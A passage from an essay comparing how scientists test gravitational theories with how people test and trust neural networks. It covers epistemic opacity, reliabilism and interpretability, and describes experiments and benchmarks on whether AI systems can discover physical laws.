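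Mercury's orbit was not a severe test of Hall's exponent, because he had chosen the exponent to fit that orbit. Similarly, a language model's high score on an exam is weak evidence if the exam's answers were in the model's training data.

### Clear only in hindsight?

These criteria are often easier to apply in hindsight. Paul Feyerabend pressed this objection against Lakatos, who allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme because it might recover, and set no limit on how long they could wait. Such recoveries happen. Laudan notes that Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years, but was substantially revised and became standard geology in the 1960s and 1970s. Failures can be just as hard to foresee, as the failure to find Vulcan was after the success with Neptune.

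The objection is strong against anyone who uses the criteria to decide which theory to work on, since that choice depends on how the theory will do in the future. It is weaker against someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction now, because that decision depends on tests that people have already run and can examine. By the 1890s, for example, anyone could see that the prediction of Neptune had passed its tests and the prediction of Vulcan had not.

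Stanford's problem is harder to answer, because people can't design a test for a kind of error they haven't imagined. In 1900, for example, nobody had tested Newton's law on starlight. Mayo would trust the specific claim that a test has probed, but not the rest of the theory. After Einstein, it was still true that Newton's law predicts the positions of the planets to within a few arcseconds, even though the law doesn't hold for everything. People who apply this rule to AI would trust a system on the kinds of question where it has passed severe tests, and would need new tests before relying on it elsewhere.

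Certainty is too high a standard for AI, because no scientific theory meets it. Astronomers in 1900 could not have guaranteed that Newton's law was right, and physicists can't guarantee that relativity is right now. This history defeats the common objection that nobody should rely on an AI system unless someone can guarantee that its answers are right.

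## Whether a machine's output can be tested part by part

When Newton's law predicted the wrong position for Uranus, astronomers could list the possible causes. When a neural network gives a wrong answer, its developers can also list its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted to fit the data. Philosophers disagree about whether a list of weights helps anyone find the error, and how much it matters if it doesn't.

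### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. He calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to believing its result. A program can therefore be opaque to its user but not to its author. A process is "essentially" opaque to people if human limits prevent them from ever knowing all those elements.

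Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a computer process can be opaque to someone. They may have no access to the steps, because the computer produces and discards them too quickly, or they may have a record of every step but be unable to check them all in a human lifetime. A programmer who understands a computer's circuits and writes a tiny program in machine code can justify everything the machine does, so the process isn't opaque to her, but most scientific computing is far too complex for this.

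Neural networks have a further problem, because people don't know how to translate the weights into claims about the thing the network predicts. Anyone with the file can inspect every weight, so the networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, as Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. A climate modeller at least knows which equations her program is meant to solve, but nobody wrote down the rule that a network follows, because training produced it.

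A small experiment by Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes this easier to picture. He trained a network on points from an imaginary landscape, whose height at position $(x,y)$ is

$$0.5\cos x\cos y + 2e^{-(x^2+y^2)/1.5} - e^{-((x-1.5)^2+(y-1.5)^2)/0.5}$$

The first term makes ripples, the second a central peak and the third a crater. The network used a common kind of unit, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive one unchanged. A network of such units divides the possible inputs into regions, and in region $k$ it computes

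$$f(\mathbf{x}) = A_k\mathbf{x} + b_k$$

which is a flat piece. Freeborn's network reproduced the landscape quite well as a patchwork of flat facets.

We could calculate every facet exactly, but no single facet corresponds to the crater. If the formula had the crater in the wrong place, we could move it by changing the two 1.5s in the last term. Moving it in the network would require changing many weights, which also help shape the peak and the ripples. Freeborn thinks networks often capture real regularities, but in fragments that each work locally and in variables that don't match the natural ones.

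### Why a good test score may not be enough

If nobody can read the weights, the obvious alternative is to measure how often the network is right. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that statistics alone can't establish the reliability of a network, or of any other model. An error rate from old cases applies to new ones only if they are alike in the ways that matter, and the data don't settle which ways those are. Suppose a curve $f$ passes through measurements taken at $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$. Then so does

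$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

for any number $c$, because the added term is zero at every measured point. By choosing $c$, we can give $g$ any value we like at a new point. The two curves have the same perfect record and can disagree completely about the next case.

Scientists overcome this by making assumptions, which can be wrong. Scorzato traces a model's errors to four sources, and the history of gravitation has examples of three. The blurred Sobral photographs were a measurement error. Clairaut's mistake about the Moon's apogee came from an approximation, and Newton's law failed for Mercury because the model itself was wrong. The fourth source is fitting free numbers to the data.

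Scorzato himself says that networks and scientific models share all these sources except approximation, which he thinks affects only some scientific models. They otherwise differ in degree, since a network has vastly more free numbers, and he argues that this complexity makes its reliability very hard to estimate. For example, changes to a photograph that no human would notice can cause a network to misclassify it, often with a stated confidence above 99%. The confidence score is not an independent check, because it comes from the same network that made the mistake.

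Scorzato concludes that nobody can assess a model's reliability without being able to interpret it. This may be too strong. A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnostic network will work at a new hospital mostly needs to know about the patients and the scanners, and would learn little from the weights. But the altered photographs are also evidence against relying on this knowledge alone, because they show that a network can classify two cases differently even when they look alike to an expert.

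Scorzato exempts uses where someone checks each output by other means, such as when a laboratory tests the materials or drugs a network proposes. His argument applies to systems that have to act before anyone can check, and to searches where it is important to know how many cases the network missed.

### The diagnostic problem

Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, focuses more on what happens after someone finds an error. In a traditional model, the numbers usually represent something. The mass of Venus, for example, is used to calculate Mercury's orbit, and astronomers can also measure it in other ways. In a neural network, it is unclear whether any single weight represents anything, so people can discover an error without being able to trace it to a parameter and repair it.

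The problem is milder for classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories. If a network that reads X-rays does badly on underexposed images, researchers can darken some good images and see whether the errors increase. If they do, the researchers know which inputs cause trouble, even though they haven't found the fault inside the network. The problem is worse for generative systems, because an output such as a predicted molecule with thousands of atoms can be wrong in countless ways, and Rathkopf notes that fixing one flaw may introduce another.

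Developers can retrain a network on examples it got wrong, and this often helps. But retraining changes many weights at once, and nobody can work out in advance which other answers will change. Le Verrier, by contrast, could calculate how a heavier Venus would change the orbits of Earth and Mars.

Rathkopf thinks scientists can still use these systems, because good scientific practice lets them manage errors they cannot trace. He defends this with the examples of AlphaFold and the weather model GenCast. He and Scorzato give the best material for a difference in kind, but neither quite argues for one. Scorzato describes a very large difference of degree.

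### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from a bad machine, makes it likely that the next cup will be good too.

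Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations under the name "computational reliabilism". Unlike Goldman, they require believers to have reasons for thinking their process reliable, and they name several sources of such reasons. The table shows what each source involves for a simulation and how much of it seems to carry over to a neural network.

| Reason for trust | For a simulation | For a neural network |
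|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves its equations correctly | Mostly missing, because there are no equations to compare it with |
| Validation | The results match measurements | The same |
| Robustness | Models built differently give the same result | Possible, but networks trained on the same data may share an error |
| Track record | The method has succeeded before | The same |
| Expert judgement | Experts assess the model and its results | Experts can assess the results, but hardly the weights |

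Testing a result for robustness means checking whether different models produce it, not just running one program twice. In one example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other tracked whole populations linked by travel. If models this different agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either.

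Losing verification is serious because scientists use it to separate a mistake in the program from a mistake in the theory. Rathkopf similarly argues that users of an opaque simulation usually know which algorithm it should carry out and only have to ask whether it does, while users of a network have no description of the algorithm it should carry out. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the demand for reasons stops, since the methods that certify a simulation need certifying too. But every kind of knowledge has this problem, so it is not a special reason to distrust machines.

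In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) compare opaque methods with scientific instruments. People can establish that a microscope is trustworthy without understanding how it works, and they think the same can be true of a neural network. One of their examples is a search for asteroids, which leave trails on photographs from the Hubble Space Telescope. Over 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. It then flagged 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. The classifier's opacity did little harm, because an expert could look at each picture. This inspection mattered a lot, since almost a third of the flagged trails went unconfirmed.

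For harder cases they propose four conditions. The training data should cover a wide range of possibilities. Researchers should keep track of the biases their choices introduce, test the method where other methods have already given answers, and trust it in new territory only when independent methods agree.

A case from cosmology shows why the range of the training data matters. A network estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from the properties of just one galaxy. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on those from another. Because the network was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell what it had learned from the first set that was missing from the second.

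The comparison with instruments is a good answer to the claim that opacity alone rules out trust. But most scientific instruments have parts that people can suspect separately, like the mirror at Sobral. A network is more like a sealed instrument that its users can test only as a whole.

### Is machine learning really different?

Some philosophers hold that machine learning differs from ordinary science because it does without theory. Boge, for example, holds that a simulation begins with a conception of the thing under study, whereas deep learning begins with a conception of the data. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that no method of learning from data can be free of theory, because every inference from past cases to new ones needs assumptions about how they are connected. In machine learning, people supply these assumptions when they formulate the problem, collect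 and select the data, design the model, train it and decide what counts as success.

On this view, the belief that machine learning is theory-free causes errors. Researchers who think they have made no assumptions don't check them, and mistake an accident of the data for a discovery. Andrews regards this as bad practice rather than something inherent in the method.

Scorzato agrees that every prediction requires assumptions but is much more pessimistic, apparently because he asks whether people can assess them. Some of the assumptions on Andrews's list are easy to test separately. If researchers suspect one batch of data, they can remove it, retrain the network and compare the results. Other assumptions, such as which new cases the trained network will treat as similar to old ones, are spread across the weights and much harder to isolate.

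A network used in careful research has some checkable structure, but most of it is in the work around the network. One reason, according to Kieval (2026) in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is that scientists normally work out what each part of a model stands for, but people who apply a general-purpose network with little theory built in skip that step.

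### The Duhem–Quine objection

A defender of AI can also attack the other side of the comparison. Pierre Duhem, and later the American philosopher W. V. Quine, argued that scientists never test a theory on its own. A prediction $P$ follows only from a theory $T$ together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$. If the prediction fails, logic permits only the conclusion that at least one of them is false:

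$$\text{not } P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } T \text{ or not } A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or not } A_n$$

When Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers explained each case by proposing an undiscovered planet. They were right about Neptune, which was disturbing Uranus, but Vulcan, the planet they proposed near Mercury, doesn't exist. If a failed prediction doesn't show which part of a theory is false, perhaps theories are no easier to test part by part than neural networks.

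A recent case strongly supports this objection. In 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, observed Sagittarius A*, the giant black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers compared the results with simulations of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole. Doboszewski and Elder recount that the astronomers identified eleven facts about the source that a good model should reproduce. None of the standard models reproduced all eleven. Two reproduced the nine that don't concern how the source varies over time. Six less standard models passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the simulations ran for longer.

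Nobody knows why the simulations fail. They may leave out some physics. One of the eleven facts may have been measured badly, the astronomers may have applied it wrongly, or the computer may predict it poorly for numerical reasons. The analysis used no machine learning, and the simulations rest on accepted physical theories. They are still opaque in the sense that scientists cannot tell which of their features account for the failures.

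The reply to Duhem and Quine is that scientists have more than logic to go on, because they can test many auxiliary assumptions separately. A little arithmetic shows how much this helps. Suppose astronomers are 95% sure of a law and 60% sure of an auxiliary assumption, that the two are independent, and that the prediction fails if either is false. The chance of failure is then $1-0.95\times0.6$, or 0.43. If the prediction does fail,

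$$P(\text{law false}) = \frac{0.05}{0.43} \approx 0.12 \qquad P(\text{assumption false}) = \frac{0.40}{0.43} \approx 0.93$$

so they should suspect the assumption. Now suppose that some other observation had already made them 99% sure of it. The same failure would give

$$P(\text{law false}) = \frac{0.05}{1-0.95\times0.99} \approx 0.84$$

and the law would become the main suspect. This is roughly what happened with Mercury as the searches for Vulcan failed.

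The method gets weaker as the number of assumptions grows. With a thousand independent assumptions, each 99.9% certain, a failed prediction raises the probability that any particular one is false from 0.10% to only 0.16%. That is still a difference of degree, and more testing would help. The black-hole researchers test some assumptions separately, for example by running different programs on the same problem to look for numerical errors.

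If Rathkopf is right that a single weight may represent nothing, a network's weights can't be tested individually. Astronomers can test the claim that Venus has a certain mass, but "weight number 40,312 is 0.07" isn't a claim about the world. At this level, theories and networks do seem to differ in kind. The Duhem–Quine objection shows that a failed prediction doesn't by itself show which part of a theory is wrong, but networks still lack the separate assumptions that scientists used to find such errors.

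### A network as the theory, and a network as its author

Much of this dispute depends on how people use the network. They can use it as the theory, by giving it a case and relying on its output, or they can use it to produce a theory, formula or argument that other people then test.

*A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes both uses and one in between. Some scientists accept an accurate network as an "oracle" without looking inside, while others try to interpret it. The "moonshot" is a machine that writes mathematical theories. Its inner workings could stay as opaque as the oracle's, since human scientists don't have to submit measurements of their brain activity when they propose a theory. Kepler's law of planetary periods, for example, can be tested without considering his ideas about harmony.

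To compare theories with networks, Kaiser and colleagues define a measure of intelligibility:

$$I = 1 - \frac{N_E}{N_O}$$

Here $N_O$ is the number of measurable quantities that a statement connects, and $N_E$ is the number of constants people had to get from data. Newton's law of gravitation connects four quantities (the force, two masses and the distance) and has one such constant, $G$, so it scores 3/4. AlphaFold 2 connects two quantities, a protein's sequence and its structure. Kaiser and colleagues estimate that it has about 4,000 such constants, so it scores about −2,000.

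The measure is rough. It counts a whole table of weights as one constant, however many numbers the table holds, so a network with a single enormous hidden layer scores −1, not far below the −1/3 of a standard turbulence model that engineers can write on one page. It also doesn't account for whether a statement is true. Still, the gap between 3/4 and −2,000 is large enough to be meaningful despite these problems.

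### One network, used both ways

Duede discusses a case that allows a direct comparison. A mathematical knot is a closed loop tangled in space. Mathematicians describe knots by their algebra, including a whole number called the signature, and by the geometry of the space around them. They suspected that the two descriptions were connected but didn't know how. In 2021 a team trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

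Suppose first that people used this network as the theory. A mathematician who needed the signature of a new knot would enter its geometry and accept the answer, which would be wrong for more than one knot in five. If she discovered an error, she could add that knot to the training data, but she couldn't tell from the error which geometric property had caused it. And since there are infinitely many knots, no number of correct answers would prove that the connection holds for all of them.

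The team did something else. They measured how strongly the network's performance depended on each input and found that three mattered most. From these three the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured that it stays close to twice the signature. They then looked for knots that would break the conjecture, and found some. Their first version had limited the gap using only the volume of the space around the knot. The corrected version, which they proved, is

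$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature of the knot $K$, $c$ is a constant, $\text{vol}$ is the volume, and $\text{inj}$ is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow that space gets at its narrowest.

The four questions from the beginning of the comparison get quite different answers in the two cases:

| Question | The network's predictions | The written inequality |
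|---|---|---|
| Can people detect an error? | Yes, by calculating the true signature | Yes, by finding a knot that breaks it |
| Can they locate it? | Not in the weights, though they might find kinds of knot that cause trouble | Yes, the limit on the gap was wrong and the slope was not |
| Can they correct it and keep the rest? | Only by retraining, which may change other answers | Yes, they changed the limit and kept the slope |
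| Can they estimate it beforehand? | About 22% of answers are wrong, for similar knots | No error is left once there is a proof |

The 22% error rate did not carry over to the theorem, because the proof doesn't use the network. The mathematicians wrote the inequality, using the network only for a hint, but the table would be the same if a machine had written every line.

Duede concludes from this case that opacity matters when people treat an output as a finding, but not when the output only suggests a hypothesis that they then justify in another way. He finds the same pattern in research on earthquakes. An existing theory of where aftershocks occur scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists learned from this that the locations were more predictable than their theory implied. They then compared the network's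 forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede notes that none of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs, and that nobody needs to know whether the network represents them. The case for an improved theory depends on how those quantities relate to the earthquakes.

Rathkopf objects that science doesn't divide neatly into suggesting ideas and justifying them. Backcountry skiers already use GenCast's forecasts to plan their day, before the weather can confirm them. Biologists who take a predicted protein structure to be roughly right are treating it as more than a hint. The objection seems right, and it means Duede's argument can defend fewer uses of AI. It doesn't undermine the argument itself, because Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people act on the output directly, as in medical diagnosis.

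Writing a theory down isn't enough either. A machine could produce a formula with ten thousand terms, or one that fits the data only because it has so many adjustable numbers, as a model with many epicycles can. A computer may be able to check a long formal proof that no human reader could follow. But a written theory does give people something they can examine part by part without the machine.

### What looking inside can add so far

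If researchers could translate a network's weights into claims about the world, the distinction between theory and author would matter much less. Such translation is one aim of interpretability research, which tries to explain how networks produce their outputs and has made real but uneven progress. Beisbart reported in October 2026 that even computer scientists still struggle to understand why AI systems give particular outputs.

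The best evidence against the diagnostic problem comes from very small errors. Some language models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (August 2025) traces this mistake to particular attention heads, the components that control which parts of the text a model draws on at each step. The paper reports that intervening on eight of these heads corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, while intervening on seven was not enough. It also describes an earlier attempt, in which researchers reduced the error rate by 21% by suppressing the concepts they thought were responsible.

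People can sometimes trace an error to one part of a network and repair it there, which a strict reading of the diagnostic problem would not allow. But the repair worked for only four of the five pairs of decimals the researchers tried, and they knew the right answer from the start. Le Verrier knew that his prediction of Mercury's motion was wrong, but not what a correct theory would look like. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of network repair works on a question like his.

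Other tools look for faults in how people built the network. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) compares four specialised programs and the language model GPT-4 on networks with known defects, such as a poor choice of mathematical function in the third layer. This kind of part-by-part testing is useful to engineers, but a network can be free of such defects and still have learned something false from its data.

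Many recent language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to supply the structure that critics say is missing. But *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that the written reasoning may not describe the model's hidden computation. To find out whether a step influenced the answer, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes.

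Readers can still check the written steps as they would check a person's argument. They can find a false premise or an arithmetical slip in the text, whatever went on inside the network. In one set of 48 cases in the same paper, separate judgements about where the first error occurred agreed 41 times. The result depends partly on how people divide the text into steps, because a step that combines a correct operation with a faulty one gives only a vague location for the error. If every written step is correct, the argument supports the answer, even if the network reached it another way.

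## Experiments: can AI systems find the law behind the data?

People can test a written law part by part, whether a person or an AI wrote it. To find out whether AI systems can produce such laws, researchers have mostly set them problems whose answers are already known. Several teams based their test on the step from Kepler to Newton, asking whether a neural network that predicts orbits accurately can also find the force behind them.

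### Accurate orbits and false forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The network had 109 million weights. Its task was to predict the next position from a list of earlier positions at regular intervals.

The network did this very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The figure slightly overstates the network's skill, because repeating a planet's last position would already account for more than 99.8% of the variation along an orbit. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

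The team then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to predict the force on each planet. A network that already used something like Newton's law to predict positions should have needed few examples. For the planets of our own solar system, the team supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Here is Newton's law beside the formula from one sample of solar systems:

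$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

The second formula doesn't contain the distance $r$. Its right-hand side always lies between 0.54 and 1, but the real force would weaken nearly 20,000-fold if a planet moved from the smallest orbit in the training data to the largest. Each of four other samples gave a different formula, and all were wrong.

These formulas don't show that the network had adopted them as laws, because symbolic regression always returns a formula. If the numbers follow no simple rule, it returns whichever formula happens to fit slightly better than the alternatives. Five samples gave five different formulas, which is more informative than any one of them. As a control, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler program, which predicts a force from the two most similar cases in its data. Symbolic regression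 on that program's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but almost nothing about that mass can be worked out from its orbit, because heavy and light planets fall towards the Sun in the same way. One could object that this made the task unfair, but the team had allowed for it by supplying two correct forces from every system in the test, after which only the distance varied. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the mass of each body can be worked out from the motion of the other. This time the search gave a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$, which at least gets weaker with distance but still isn't Newton's law.

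### The inductive bias probe

A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of pattern its predictions tend to follow when it goes beyond its data. Vafa and colleagues developed a general test for this bias, called an inductive bias probe. They train a network on a few examples of a new task and look at what it predicts for cases the examples don't cover.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out each move: left, right or stay. If it starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second. Researchers give each pad an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on some sequences of calls with the matching labels. A network that keeps track of the frog will give the same label to every sequence that ends on the same pad, including sequences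 that were not among the examples. The researchers repeat this with many arbitrary labellings and calculate two scores:

- how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end on the same pad
- how often it gives different labels to sequences that end on different pads

A network that always output 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, even though every next move it had predicted in its original task was legal.

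For orbits, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities take the place of the lily pad, because in Newton's mechanics this state determines everything that happens next. The team made 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on the state and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

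Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, but the board it produced frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept only as much information about the board as its original task required. Ptolemy's model of the Moon was similarly flawed, predicting the Moon's direction well but its distance badly.

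The probe can only test for a theory that researchers name, so it can show that a network doesn't generalise as Newton's mechanics would, but not what rule the network follows instead. A hundred examples may also be too few to reveal something the network does contain. Keyon Vafa told MIT that his team was asking only whether AI models had so far moved from prediction to understanding, not whether they could.

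### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the network's design and changed three of them.

Liu's team started with the coordinates. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training it had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only partly. When the team tried to read positions from the transformer's internal numbers, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't place a planet precisely can't work out its distance from the Sun or the square of that distance, so the team supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers instead.

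This caused small errors in one predicted position to carry over into the next, and the simulated planets soon fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

The last change was to the number of past positions the network could use. Newton's mechanics needs only two. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is

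$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf{a}(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at a steady speed, and the last adds the acceleration $\mathbf{a}$ due to gravity. A network limited to two positions has to compute the last term somehow, whereas one with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

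That seems to have happened. The table shows, again as R², how accurately the team could read two kinds of quantity from inside the network.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by predictive accuracy alone would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

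This result is good evidence that transformers can represent forces, but weaker evidence that they can discover a law. The simulations had one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. A network that predicts well from two positions can also hardly avoid computing the acceleration. Liu and colleagues found the force because they knew what to look for, and they acknowledge that the network doesn't produce an equation. Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network would use it for a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests.

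### Newton's laws of motion built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had already extracted the law of gravitation from a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), by putting much more physics into the network. They used NASA's data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained the network on thirty years of data, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept three more years for validation.

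Their network calculates the acceleration of body $i$ as

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{f}_{ij} \qquad \text{with } \mathbf{f}_{ij} = -\mathbf{f}_{ji}$$

Here $v_i$ is an adjustable number for each body, and a small neural network computes $\mathbf{f}_{ij}$ from the separation of the two bodies and their two numbers. The division by $v_i$ comes from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. The minus sign comes from his third law, that bodies act on each other with equal and opposite forces. This design lets people interpret $\mathbf{f}_{ij}$ as a force and $v_i$ as a mass.

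The team ran symbolic regression on 500 of the network's force values, and the best formula was Newton's law of gravitation. When they refitted the masses with this formula, they got nearly the true values. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network, and people can apply it to a galaxy, where the network would be useless. Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without making some assumptions.

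Other systems need less help of this kind. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a purpose-built program that runs simulated experiments with balls and springs. In a typical test, the program found about 50 general laws, including Newton's second law, which Lemos's team had built into their own system.

| Study | Data | What people built in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemos and colleagues | 31 real bodies | Two laws of motion and a mass for each body | The law of gravitation and the masses |
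| Liu and colleagues | One simulated planet at a time | Continuous coordinates, training noise and a limit of two past positions | Forces that researchers could read inside the network |
| Vafa and colleagues | Up to ten simulated planets at a time | Almost nothing about physics | Accurate positions but no consistent force law |

These experiments are strong evidence that neural networks are not limited in principle to curve-fitting. The results differ largely because the networks were designed differently, but the designers already knew Newton's law. Someone who had never heard of it would have had little reason to limit a network to two past positions, and the better predictions from 100 would have discouraged them from trying. To find an unknown law, researchers would have to try several designs and test each on quantities it was not trained to predict, much as Kepler tested his model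 of Mars on distances.

### Language models that run experiments

Large language models are trained on text about Newton, so asking one for the law of gravitation mostly tests recall. Researchers therefore test models in invented worlds with different laws.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng et al., 2025) contains 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics. In one kind of task, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of the square. An AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write, chooses experiments, receives the results and submits an equation. The equation must have the right form, but the values of its constants don't have to be right. GPT-5 did best of the models in the original tests. It scored 75.9% overall and 40.3% when the hidden law was part of a complex system, according to PaperNotes' *NewtonBench*, a summary of the paper.

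These tasks leave out some of the hardest work because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the agent already knows which variables matter. The astronomers who studied Mercury's orbit had to work that out themselves.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) made the problem more open-ended. It has 22 worlds with features such as hidden particles, extra dimensions and forces that periodically reverse. The agent places test particles, decides when to measure them and receives slightly noisy positions. After several rounds, it submits a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation of the physics. The agent passes only if the program's squared prediction error is below 10% of the natural variation in the particles' motion and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model scores the explanation using a marking scheme that experts wrote.

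The team tested 11 models. The table gives results for four of them.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Average explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.5 had a prediction error about five times smaller than Claude Opus 4.7's, yet it passed fewer worlds. After four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept getting better but its explanations did not noticeably improve. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers, roughly as medieval astronomers do in the popular story about epicycles. Claude Opus 4.7 started more slowly but kept improving its explanations for as long as it could run experiments.

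Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the simulator picked the starting positions at random. They had most trouble with worlds that contained something hidden. Inferring unseen particles from the motion of visible ones is the same kind of problem Le Verrier faced with Uranus. In another case, an agent failed to discover that the force was changing because it took measurements at too few different times.

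The explanation scores may be biased, because Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them and the highest scorer comes from the same company. But it rated GPT-5.5's explanations above those of Claude Opus 4.7 whenever the agents had eight rounds or fewer, which a simple bias towards Claude models would not produce.

### Formulas that fit and formulas that make sense

Newer models do better, though the tests also differ. In September 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues tested 14 models on 118 problems from current research in six disciplines (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*). Each problem came in two versions.

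In the "real" version, the model gets scientific data and looks for a better formula than the published ones. A score of 0.5 means its formula predicts unseen data as well as the best published formula, and 1 means perfect prediction. GPT-6 had the highest average, 0.51, roughly level with the published research.

In the "parallel" version, the researchers add something new to a published law and hide the result in a simulator that the model can query. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of problems, while the much older GPT-4o-mini never did.

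The study also shows how much of this is memory. Before giving the models any data, the researchers asked them to write each published formula from a description of its variables. All 14 models could do this for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46. In the parallel version, the models found at least the published part of the law in 92% of attempts on the 11 familiar problems and 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. But they found the whole law in only about 12% or 13% of attempts, whether or not the formula was familiar. For example, all 14 models recovered the textbook part of an altered Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, but none found what the researchers had added.

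Accurate predictions were also a poor guide to scientific validity. The researchers checked each formula against physical requirements from the literature. When they compared two models' formulas for the same problem, the one that fitted the data better was also the more scientifically valid in 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. But a physicist can find the term that produces such a peak, ask what it represents and remove it.

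Huang and colleagues also found that models often pass over their own better formulas. They had GPT-5.4-mini choose among five of its own finished formulas. In 60% of cases, another candidate was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity, and better on at least one. So some failures come from misjudging laws the model has already found.

### Noticing an anomaly without a hint

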